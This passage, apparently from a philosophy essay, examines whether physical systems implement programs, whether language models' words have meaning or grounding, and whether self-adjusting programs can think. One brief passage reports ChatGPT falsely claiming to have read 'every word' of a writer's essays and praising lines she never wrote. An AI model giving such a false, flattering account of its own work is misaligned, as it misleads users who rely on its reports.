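Chalmers avoids this result by requiring an implementation to mirror the structure within each state. A computer's state has many parts, such as the contents of each memory location, and a program determines how each part changes in response to the others. On his account, a physical thing runs the program only if it has a separate region for each part and those regions would affect one another as the program requires, whatever combination of states they were in. Keeping a record no longer helps unless every part records the states of all the others. A device with only three such parts would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Nothing in Searle's wall grows like this, and its molecules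 almost certainly don't affect one another as the parts of Wordstar do.

Chalmers concedes that his definition still lets in these impossibly large devices. He thinks it needs a further condition, perhaps that the same kind of causal mechanism must underlie each rule, but he leaves the details open. The definition may also exclude too much, since a real computer can keep the same item in different places at different times. And he has argued only that running a program is an objective matter. He calls this the easy half, because he still has to show that minds arise from the kind of organisation a program describes.

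A newer result reinforces the worry about complicated mappings. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Sutter and colleagues have in effect produced a stronger triviality argument, which gets past conditions about causes and about what would have happened. Philosophers had presumed that such conditions could block triviality arguments. But a system can match a program under every intervention if we may translate between their states in any way we like. As with the monitor and the rock, the match may then be due mostly to the translation. A good account of implementation therefore has to limit the translation as well as the behaviour of the system.

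### Possibilities that never arise

Chalmers's reply depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, and some philosophers doubt that this can matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states of an automaton running a program. If a mind depends only on what actually happens in it, that might be enough to cause trouble for computationalists.

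Chalmers mentions a related argument by Maudlin. Suppose an engineer blocks a connection in an idle part of a computer. The machine would no longer respond correctly in some situations, so strictly speaking it no longer runs the same program, even though nothing that happens in it has changed. If the machine was conscious, it is hard to believe that the block could change its experience.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that running a program is enough for consciousness, but a less serious one for claims about thinking. Suppose one student adds 68 and 57, while another has memorised the answer and knows nothing about addition. Both write 125, but we distinguish them partly by what they would have written if asked to add 68 and 58. We already rely on what would have happened in other circumstances when we say that someone worked out an answer or believes something because of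 the evidence.

### Computing as the function of a mechanism

Piccinini offers another way of excluding rocks. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, report that he criticises accounts based on simple mappings because they make it too easy to find computations everywhere. His own account starts from what a mechanism does. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and had it before anyone knew. On Piccinini's account, a computer, unlike a stomach, is a mechanism whose function is to turn some states into others according to a rule. The rule depends only on certain differences between the states, such as high versus low voltage, and not on their other physical properties.

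A stomach fails this test because its work depends on the chemistry of food, and a rock fails because it has no function. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) denies that a flying rock computes its path, even though someone could later match its positions with symbols. A computing system must be physically organised so that other things can set and read its states, and so that its changes reliably follow the steps of the abstract process.

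An account based on functions also allows for mistakes. If one of a calculator's keys sticks, we call the calculator faulty, whereas on a pure mapping account it perfectly implements some other program. This helps to answer Ross, who argued that nothing physical settles which mathematical function a machine computes. But the answer works only if the machine's function doesn't just come from us. A calculator's function does seem to come from its designers and users, while a brain might get its functions from natural selection. If functions always come from history in this way, the account has the awkward result that a computer assembled by a cosmic accident wouldn't compute anything, even though it would work exactly like one from a factory.

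### Do symbols need an observer?

Searle admitted that a better definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that his wall runs Wordstar. According to the philosopher Preston, Searle considered a second argument more fundamental. He argued that mass and gravity are features of the physical world, but being a 0 or a 1 is not. A physical state is a symbol only if someone uses or interprets it as one. Searle compares this to how a natural object shaped like a chair would be a chair only for people who used it or regarded it as one.

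Searle argues that this also undermines the computationalists' reply that inner agents are harmless if simple enough, because even the simplest agents need someone to treat the states they handle as 0s and 1s. A laptop's user does that, but a brain has no user. He thinks the brain no more literally computes an object's shape from its shading than a nail computes how far to go into a board when a hammer hits it.

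The comparison with chairs supports Searle less than it seems to. Whether a boulder is a chair may depend on us, but its ability to hold a person's weight does not. Running a program seems to depend on us in some respects but not in others. Searle notes that we explain what a computer does by the program it is running. For example, pressing "x" can delete a letter in the text editor vi, but normally inserts an "x" in the editor emacs. He says such explanations work because they refer indirectly to the programmer's intentions. But if the same machine had come about by accident, the key would still delete a letter, and the machine's organisation would still explain why. An engineer could find this out without knowing what anyone intended.

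In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, revives Searle's argument. He argues that physical processes are continuous while a computation needs a finite set of symbols, so someone with experiences, whom he calls a mapmaker, has to divide the physical states into symbols. He grants that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage by itself. But a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event that makes no difference to the computation, and he thinks this is because the mapmaker decided to count both voltages as the same symbol.

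Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read them, the same voltages are a melody, the melody played backwards, a list of stock prices or noise. Lerchner concludes that Piccinini's account still needs a mapmaker, only less visibly. He also concludes that computation can't produce consciousness, because a conscious mapmaker has to exist before any computation can. In his view, thinking combines concepts that come from experience, whereas a computer only handles tokens that people have assigned to those concepts.

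Ma and Kanai reply that this confuses interpreting a system with the system implementing a program. Whether a voltage opens the next gate doesn't depend on whether anyone interprets it as a "1". This also answers the point about 2.0 and 2.1 volts. If the next transistor responds the same way to both, the difference doesn't change what the circuit does, whether or not anyone has decided to ignore it. They add that a single series of voltages does fit many descriptions, but that a working machine also has ways of responding to other inputs and to interference, which rule out most of those descriptions.

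They suggest that a computational property belongs to the system itself only if it stays the same when we rename the system's states consistently. A triangle's angles pass a similar test, because they don't change when we turn the axes we plot it on. Computing AND fails, because the same gate computes OR when we swap the labels, but giving one of two outputs only when both inputs are at a particular level passes. Lerchner's melody example shows that voltages don't carry their own interpretation. That matters for what symbols mean, but a program is a pattern of changes among symbols, and the pattern is the same whether the voltages stand for notes or prices.

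Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that appealing to mechanisms isn't enough, because someone still has to choose what to count as a state, where the system ends and how to match its states with those of a computation, and the physical facts don't settle these choices. Ma and Kanai accept that scientists have to choose variables and boundaries, but point out that scientists do this whatever they study. One biologist may describe the heart as a pump and another as a gland, and neither creates what they describe. A bad choice will also lead to false predictions about what happens when someone interferes with the system.

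Some dependence on an observer therefore remains, but it is much weaker than Searle and Lerchner need for their arguments. We choose the names of the symbols, the level of detail and which of a machine's programs to talk about, but none of these choices can make a wall run a word processor.

Computationalists face a problem because one object can run several programs. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to run several complex automata at the same time. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds at once. Chalmers accepts this for a computer running two sufficiently advanced programs. It is harder to accept for a person, because each person seems to be only one thinker.

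### Whether brains run programs

If implementation is as demanding as Chalmers and Piccinini claim, Searle can no longer say that brains are digital computers in the trivial sense in which everything is. He can still use his second argument, that a thing runs a program only relative to people who treat it as doing so. But then to say that a machine runs a program is only to say how people use or describe it, and that can't show that the machine lacks thought. His Chinese room argument doesn't have this difficulty, because there he assumes that a program is running and asks whether that is enough for thinking.

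Computationalists no longer have to say that rocks think, but their view now includes a factual claim about the brain that could be false. Nothing in the brain might correspond to the separate states a program requires, or tiny differences in timing and chemistry might matter too much for such states to explain what people do.

Finding a program that imitates the brain would not be enough, because an automaton can simulate a system without being a good description of how it works. In *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the Gifford Lectures, Putnam argues that an automaton can simulate any physical system for a limited time and to a limited accuracy. Yet below the speed of sound, for instance, we understand the air around an aeroplane better as a continuous fluid than as an automaton. Putnam thinks the interesting question is whether a program would be an illuminating description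 of human intelligence, and that we can find out only by trying to simulate that intelligence.

Searle expects the answer to be no. He cites a 1959 study of the frog's visual system, which described a kind of nerve fibre that starts firing when a sharp edge of any shape moves into its part of the visual field and stops there, and then keeps firing. Searle says that once we understand such cells, talk of a program is irrelevant. But the description also identifies which differences in the input affect the cell and which don't, and that is part of what someone looking for a program would want to know. It doesn't show whether the rest of the frog's brain works in steps that a program could describe.

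Language models are a much easier case. The computers they run on have separate states that engineers designed to follow a program's rules, and those states would follow the rules for other inputs too. So a language model runs a program by any reasonable standard of implementation, while the retort "So do you" is still a hypothesis about the brain.

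## What makes a symbol mean something to the system that uses it

Critics often grant that a language model runs an impressive program but object that its words mean something only to the people who read them. This objection relies on the difference between original and derived meaning.

The printed sentence "It is raining" has derived meaning. It is about the weather because English speakers use marks of that shape to talk about the weather. A person's belief that it is raining seems to have original meaning, since it is about the weather whether or not anyone interprets it. Some meaning has to be original, because if every thought got its meaning from another interpreter's thoughts, the chain would never end and nothing would mean anything.

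If mechanism is true, though, the belief is a physical state too, and a pattern of firing neurons is no more labelled with a meaning than a pattern of voltages is. Someone who says that a machine's symbols mean something only to us therefore needs a theory of what gives human states their meaning that excludes the machine without excluding any people.

### Contact with things

In his 1985 address "Machines and the Mental", Fred Dretske argued that computers lack the causal links with things that he thought give signs their meaning. Hauser, in his debate with Rapaport, points out that a computer can store "dogs are animals" as a line of code, though no real dog ever triggers its symbol for dogs. Hauser prefers this version of the objection to Searle's because anyone can check whether dogs affect a symbol without knowing whether the machine is conscious.

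He then applies the proposal to people. Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child, wrote books full of words for things she couldn't see or hear. If a word's meaning depends on perceiving what it stands for, many of those words meant little or nothing to her. Hauser finds this absurd. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and that colours are qualities sighted people see because of how surfaces reflect light, so she can surely use "red" to talk about red.

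Numerals are an even harder case for Dretske. Hauser's point about key presses showed that a calculator could have enough contact with things to count them. Dretske can't easily require more contact than that, because a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the times she carried a digit while adding in her head.

Keller's case is weaker than it looks, since she learned words through touch and understood "water" while it ran over her hand. Hauser himself allows that a thinker may need perceptual contact with some things before any of her words can mean anything. This is close to the view of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared a system that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more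 unknown symbols. His solution was to connect a basic set of symbols to the ability to recognise things and build the rest from those. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

Harnad's version includes Keller and excludes a system that has only text. But contact alone doesn't explain how a thought can be wrong. Suppose I see a fox at dusk and think "dog". If my symbol means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox at dusk", and I haven't made a mistake. Dretske later tried to solve this by appealing to what a creature has learned.

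### A job acquired through selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains error by comparing signs to organs. A heart's job is to pump blood, because pumping blood is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that job but fails at it. Signs can have jobs too. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when danger was nearby, so on Millikan's theory the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. On the same theory, a frog that snaps at a metal pellet has made a mistake, because pellets didn't feed its ancestors.

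Natural selection could not have acted on thoughts about carburettors. Millikan answers that selection produced ways of learning, which give new mental states new functions.

Donald Davidson described a difficult case for any theory that relies on history. In 1987 he imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate walks to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it has no thoughts. It can't recognise his friends, for example, because it has never met them. In 1984, Millikan had reached the same verdict about an accidental double.

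This doesn't exclude anyone who has ever lived, and a person's history is at least public, unlike her consciousness. A defender can add that if lightning made a perfect copy of a banknote, the copy wouldn't be money. But it is easy to see why it matters who issued money, and much harder to believe that the duplicate goes to the coat for its key without thinking the key is there. If learning can supply the missing history, the duplicate will at least start to have thoughts as it gets used to its surroundings.

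Selection is also a poor reason for excluding language models, because training selects the settings that give better results. The dispute is over what function training gives the models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that since developers train models to predict pieces of text, any beliefs they have are about which pieces go together. By the same reasoning, our beliefs would all be about leaving descendants, since natural selection favoured ancestors who left them, but most of our beliefs aren't about that. Keeping track of predators helped our ancestors leave descendants, and keeping track of cities might likewise help a model predict text about cities. Whether a model keeps track of cities depends on what happens inside it.

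### A place in a network of inferences

According to conceptual-role theories, a symbol gets its meaning from its part in reasoning. The easiest example is "and". To mean *and* by a word is to be ready to infer a joined statement from two separate ones, and either of those from the joined statement. This account fits people well, since "and" doesn't name anything they can see, and it also fits machines. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that the relations among a model's internal states could capture important aspects of meaning in this way.

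Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that many things follow the same pattern without meaning anything. For example, a lamp may light only if two switches are both on. They conclude that a model means *and* by "and" only if the strings it joins are already statements. This is a fair objection to treating the pattern as sufficient for meaning, but it doesn't settle whether the strings are statements.

The meaning of names is harder to explain. The five-line deduction about a key worked equally well for the unrelated subject of Ann's being in Rome. Adding more connections would rule out some interpretations, since a coat can hang in a cupboard and Rome can't. But a pattern of inferences still seems unable to pick out a particular city unless something connects it to that city.

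A case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) shows that inferential role can also pick out the wrong referent when a person uses a name. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. Everything Lucy would infer using the name fits Gödel better, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. She has no direct contact with Peano either. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that she refers to him because she picked up the name from people who already used it for him. Language models pick up names from people too, so perhaps they can refer in the same way.

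### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. They expected it to fail when the other person asked how to fend off an attacking bear with sticks, because it had never connected the words with bears or sticks. Today's language models, trained on far more text than the octopus saw, answer such requests, so the story no longer works as a prediction about performance. The dispute is now about what the models' answers mean. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

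Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer this argument:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

In support of the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and takes it for a flying mammal. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally thinks that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to say that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. For them, it is enough that her thought about the animal led her to speak, even if she made no conscious decision about the word.

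If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out Sita's sentence, it would mean nothing, though we would still read it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we read chatbots' text this way, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that we can learn a lot from it.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. In their example, a doctor wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medicine at six. It is five o'clock, but his watch stopped an hour ago and reads four. He points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives Jane the medicine at seven. Stone and Stojnić say that the nurse followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor had something else in mind. They take this to show that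 the meaning of a sentence is public and can differ from what the speaker intends.

We judge meaning by what the speaker intended in Sita's case, and by what the words ordinarily mean in the doctor's. But the doctor did intend to speak English and to give an instruction, so his case doesn't show that words can have meaning without any intentions, only that their meaning can differ from what the speaker intended.

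Stone and Stojnić have a better argument, based on how people criticize chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It claimed to have read "every word" and praised lines she never wrote. We can call that claim false only if it means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that it is false on the meaning we pretend it has, but that is a roundabout way to describe what looks like a simple falsehood.

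In older systems, designers arguably supplied the meaning. When a railway sign shows a delay, someone has decided which words report which facts. Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody made such decisions for a chatbot's sentences. If those sentences have meaning, it must come from the public language or from something in the model. Meaning from the public language wouldn't show that the model thinks, just as a sign can display accurate information about a train without thinking about it. Stone and Stojnić leave aside the harder question of whether a chatbot means anything by its output.

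That question depends on the second premise, that models lack the right intentions, which is the more contestable of the two. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that software first cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so they infer that nothing in the model could settle which one it means. But starting from that number, the model calculates a different result for "bat" depending on the words around it. This removes their reason for thinking that the model couldn't have a concept of either kind of bat, though it doesn't prove that it has one.

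They also describe how Sita would tell someone the way to New York University. She remembers which train goes there and wants to be helpful, whereas a model calculates which text is likely to come next. The contrast is unfair because it describes Sita in terms of beliefs and the model in terms of arithmetic, and a description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention trains either.

Finally, they ask us to imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model would end up with the same settings, so they conclude that the model isn't sensitive to meaning. But it is hard to see why people who meant such different things would write the same sentences equally often. And if we changed the world but kept every signal from a woman's senses the same, her brain would end up the same too. The test shows that text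 doesn't logically guarantee what it is about, which is also true of sensory signals.

### Starting from what we observe

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that this whole debate starts in the wrong place. They argue roughly as follows:

- We observe that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
- Answering is good evidence of knowledge, knowledge of belief, and action of intentions and goals.
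- So ChatGPT very probably has all of these and is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that the view it defends is neutral about consciousness. Cappelen and Dever deny being functionalists. They say that answering questions is evidence of a mind, not what makes something a mind. They are untroubled by Searle's room and Block's nation because evidence can be strong without being infallible. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him.

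Cappelen and Dever approach the grounding problem by starting with what a system can do. We knew that people could use "Paris" to talk about Paris long before anyone had a good theory of how they do it. Cappelen and Dever think we also know, by observation, that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is in France. They conclude that ChatGPT must have whatever grounding requires, and that philosophers should adjust their theories to fit.

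The most doubtful premise in their case is that we observe understanding. They argue that people are excellent detectors of minds and have made billions of such judgments about chatbots. But those judgments all rely on the same sign, fluent and relevant text, so their number adds little if the sign is misleading. People also see motives in moving triangles, and Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with a program that matched key words. The evidence against Jones would be much weaker on a film set, where people arrange knives and corpses to look convincing. Similarly, developers train language models on what people have written, so we should expect the models to show the usual signs of a mind whether or not they have one.

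Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT's mistakes with Guinzburg don't show that it has no mind, since children make things up too. But her experience does show that ChatGPT can seem to report reading an essay it hasn't read. We then need to know what produced the words, and we may not be able to find out by observing the conversation.

They are more convincing when they deny that text cuts a model off from the world. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble. ChatGPT was 99.9 percent confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, that confidence fell to zero. The model received only words, but someone who hears about a bag of marbles over the telephone also learns about the marbles from words alone.

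### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that models often produce true and useful sentences, but argue that the models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it. Their first premise is that a system grounds its symbols only through its own engagement with the world. People do this by perceiving and handling things, through reliable causal links to them, and by taking part in communities whose members are accountable for what they say. Their second premise is that a model deals only with content that people have already produced. They conclude that the model's success derives from the people who produced that content. On this view, the model has learned that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that Paris is the capital.

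They present the comparison mathematically. For a person in situation *h*, who has certain background knowledge and a question, let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) be the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

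meaning that every claim in the answer is also among the human claims. If the texts support "light" and "carbon dioxide" as answers to a question about plants but don't support "soil", a model that lists all three has failed.

This is a useful definition of reliability, but it doesn't establish anything about grounding, since a system without grounding could pass and a person with it could fail. In their diagram, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world, but none runs from the model. They also treat interpreting the output as something only human users do. Both features illustrate their conclusion about grounding but aren't evidence for it.

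Floridi and colleagues' contrast between learning about Paris and learning what people say about it is also less clear than it seems. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France learned it from other people's words. Floridi and colleagues can answer, as Harnad would, that these people have perceived other cities, or at least streets and buildings, which gives them a basis for understanding what they are told. That is a real difference between a person and a model trained only on text, but it is much harder to find between a person and a model with a camera.

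### Images and actions

Many systems now work with more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that process images, and models that act, observe the results and use them to decide what to do next. A separate program, called a harness, runs this loop by passing the model's instructions to tools and returning the results.

Such systems meet at least part of Dretske's demand. A dog in front of a camera can lead a model to produce "dog". When a model changes a piece of software, runs it and reports that it crashed, the crash helps cause the report. The model can also test its diagnosis of the fault by changing the software again. Its symbols for files and errors are then linked much more closely to what they stand for than Lucy's "Peano" is to Peano.

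Floridi and colleagues deny that this is grounding. In their view, an image file is one more representation, so a model that connects "Paris" with a pattern of pixels has only connected two representations. They say the same about a robot's sensor readings. They also cite Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), who found that models trained on images as well as text differ from people in their grasp of what can be done with objects.

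That finding is evidence of a limited grasp of objects, which better training might improve. The argument about representations is meant to apply however good the training is, but it also applies to people. When we see or hear a dog, the brain receives only nerve signals from the eyes and ears. If receiving only signals from a thing cuts a system off from it, we are cut off too. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is "experiential" while a robot's processing is not. If they mean that people are conscious and robots aren't, they have made consciousness the test of grounding, and that test lacks the advantage Hauser saw in Dretske's proposal, that anyone could check whether a system meets it.

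Adding a camera doesn't by itself give a model its own standard for using "dog" correctly. If a fox at dusk makes the model produce "dog", it is wrong by our standards, but to say it is wrong by its own, we need a reason to think that one of its states has the job of keeping track of dogs. The most obvious place to look for such a job is in how the system changes when it makes mistakes.

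## Whether a program that adjusts itself is any closer to thinking

Learning from mistakes is also the usual answer to an old objection, that a machine can only do what someone has told it to do. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's French account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In one of the long notes she added, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

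### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) thought that Lovelace was right on the evidence she had, but that the Analytical Engine might still have been able to learn. The engine was a universal machine, so if any digital machine can learn, the engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed.

Turing added that machines often surprised him. He suspected that people think this impossible because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. But a program can scramble numbers unpredictably without originating anything of interest, and Turing expected his critics to say that his surprise was no credit to the machine. He gave a better answer when he described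 a machine that learns from a teacher.

Turing estimated that a program for his imitation game might need up to a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would take about fifty years to write it. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, more like a child's mind, and then educating it. Its builders would design it so that it became less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Turing noted that this doesn't presuppose any feelings in the machine.

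Rewards and punishments teach slowly because each one carries so little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to tell the machine things as well. Suppose the machine has stored "Everything that teacher says is true", and the teacher says, "Do your homework now." The machine combines the two and is built to then start the homework. The teacher could therefore change what the machine does either by conditioning it or by telling it something. Philosophers now disagree about whether anyone can change a language model in the second way.

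### Samuel's draughts program

By 1960, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to play draughts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener was impressed by what such programs could do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common saying that a machine can only produce what someone has put into it.

As Wiener described it, a simple game-playing machine gives numerical weights to factors such as the pieces it has gained and how freely its pieces can move. It uses these weights to score each legal move, then picks the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops periodically to examine past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and continues with those. After ten to twenty hours of this, a draughts machine could beat the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy at finishing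 a won game, because it used the same strategy at every stage. Although its list of factors was fixed, Wiener thought the machine showed originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted its strategy.

Samuel disagreed. In a reply excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions the machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's".

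"Put in" is ambiguous here. Samuel put in a rule for finding the weights but did not choose their final values, which also depended on the games the program played. If that is enough for the weights to count as something he put in, his claim is true of the machine. But if mechanism is true, much the same holds for people, because what a person does results from what they inherited and what has happened to them since. Turing had asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Samuel evidently expected his readers to reject the idea that people are mechanical, but anyone who accepts it needs a different reason for denying that the machine originated its strategy.

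The statistician I. J. Good (1962) recalled a cliché from early computing conferences, that a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought it was becoming less convincing now that programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems. Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper by Wiener, found the comparison between brains and computers less one-sided than Wiener had, but still held that computers have no independent will or purpose. To judge Samuel's claim, we need to know how a machine changes when it adjusts itself.

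### One step of learning

Most machine learning today consists of adjusting numbers to reduce errors, and a program with a single adjustable number is enough to show how. Suppose it multiplies its input *x* by a setting *w*:

output = *w* × *x*

The setting starts at 0.5. A teacher gives the program the input 2 and tells it that the right answer, called the target, is 3. The program's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 2. To improve, it needs a measure of how bad the output is, called the loss. A common choice is half the squared error:

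loss = ½ × (output − target)² = ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2

It also needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases. For this loss, calculus gives

gradient = (output − target) × *x* = (1 − 3) × 2 = −4

We can check this by making a small change. If *w* rises by 0.01 to 0.51, the output becomes 1.02 and the loss becomes 1.9602. The loss has fallen by about 0.04, which is four times the change in *w*. So raising *w* will reduce the error. The size of the step depends on another number, the learning rate. If the rate is 0.1,

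new *w* = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9

and the output for the same input moves from 1 to 1.8. The program can then repeat the process:

| Steps taken | *w* | Output when *x* = 2 | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.72 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 0.26 | −1.44 |
| 3 | 1.284 | 2.568 | 0.09 | −0.86 |

The setting approaches 1.5, which would give exactly 3. With that setting, the program would answer 6 to the input 4, whether or not 6 was correct, even though nobody had shown it a 4. The adjustment also doesn't depend on whether 3 was the right target. If the teacher had typed 30 by mistake, the program's answer would have moved towards 30.

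Gottlieb and colleagues describe the same cycle in language models, which have billions of settings. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), a program measures the loss, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates a gradient for every setting at once. The program then changes all the settings slightly and repeats the cycle on more text.

### How a fixed program can do the same

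A machine that changes its own rules may still be just running a program. Turing noticed that the idea of a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, which seems to leave no room for them to change. He answered that learning changes only less basic rules, while the complete rules stay the same throughout. He suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States.

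We can describe the small program above in either way. On one description, its rule was first "multiply by 0.5" and later "multiply by 0.9". On the other, it has a number in a memory cell and two rules that never change:

1. Multiply the input by the number in the cell.
2. If a target arrives, add 0.1 × (target − output) × input to the number in the cell.

The two descriptions predict the same outputs for any series of inputs and targets.

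The same method works for any program that rewrites its own instructions. Store those instructions in the memory of a second machine, and give that machine a fixed program that reads whichever instruction comes next and carries it out. If the instruction is to alter another instruction, the fixed program alters the stored copy. After each instruction, the stored copy matches the original program as it now stands, so the two machines go on giving the same outputs. The second machine is a universal machine, and all it needs is more memory and more time. (If the original program uses chance, the second machine needs the same source of random numbers.)

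Self-adjustment never takes a machine beyond computation. Wiener thought that the brain's strength lay in its capacity to modify itself into a new machine, but a program can do that too. If Searle's Chinese room argument works against fixed programs, it also works against programs that learn. The rule book could tell the man when to cross out its rules and write in new ones, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. But someone who believes that a fixed program could think has no new reason for doubt when told that a machine "only adjusts itself to data".

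The equivalence concerns only what the machines compute. If a mark of thinking depends on how a machine got its settings, learning could still make a difference.

### What learning might do for meaning

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske argued that learning can give an inner state a function, and therefore content. Suppose a young jay eats a butterfly with orange and black wings and gets sick. A certain brain state occurs whenever the bird sees such wings. Before the meal, this state did nothing to stop the bird from eating, but now it makes the bird turn away. The state acquired this effect *because* it tends to occur when poisonous butterflies are near. On Dretske's view, its function is now to indicate them, so the bird is mistaken if a harmless butterfly with similar wings triggers it.

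On this account, meaning would also help explain behaviour. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches on a boiler, but only because an engineer connected the strip to the boiler. The jay's state became connected to its movements without anyone designing the connection, because of what the state indicates. Dretske could therefore say that the bird turns away partly because of what its state means. He didn't think instincts qualify, because natural selection explains why there are birds with a certain connection in their brains, but not how a particular bird came to have it.

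On this theory, Samuel supplied the sign when he told his program to measure how freely its pieces could move. But the games determined how much that measurement affected its play, and they did so because mobile pieces tend to go with winning. A language model's designers supply even less, since nobody chooses which features of a text its settings will respond to. If Dretske is right, training could give some of the model's states a function, though it is disputed whether they would then be about the world or only about words.

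Copying raises a problem for Dretske's theory that internal states get their meaning through learning. A company can train a model once and then copy the settings to thousands of computers, which have never learned anything themselves. A follower of Dretske can reply that the copies inherit their functions, because each setting still has its value as a result of the training. But if a programmer typed in the same numbers by luck, the program would be like Davidson's swamp duplicate. It would answer every question as the trained one does, but on this theory its states would have no meaning. Learning may well explain how a thinker's states got their meaning, but if the meaning depends on that history, nobody could tell whether a system's states have it just by studying how the system works now.

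### The argument from rationality

Others have looked at how models handle evidence rather than at where their settings came from. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer this argument:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Both premises can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think, even though they sound contradictory. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang call something rational if most of its inferences are correct, and call an inference correct if its premises entail or support the conclusion. They allow that rational people often make mistakes.

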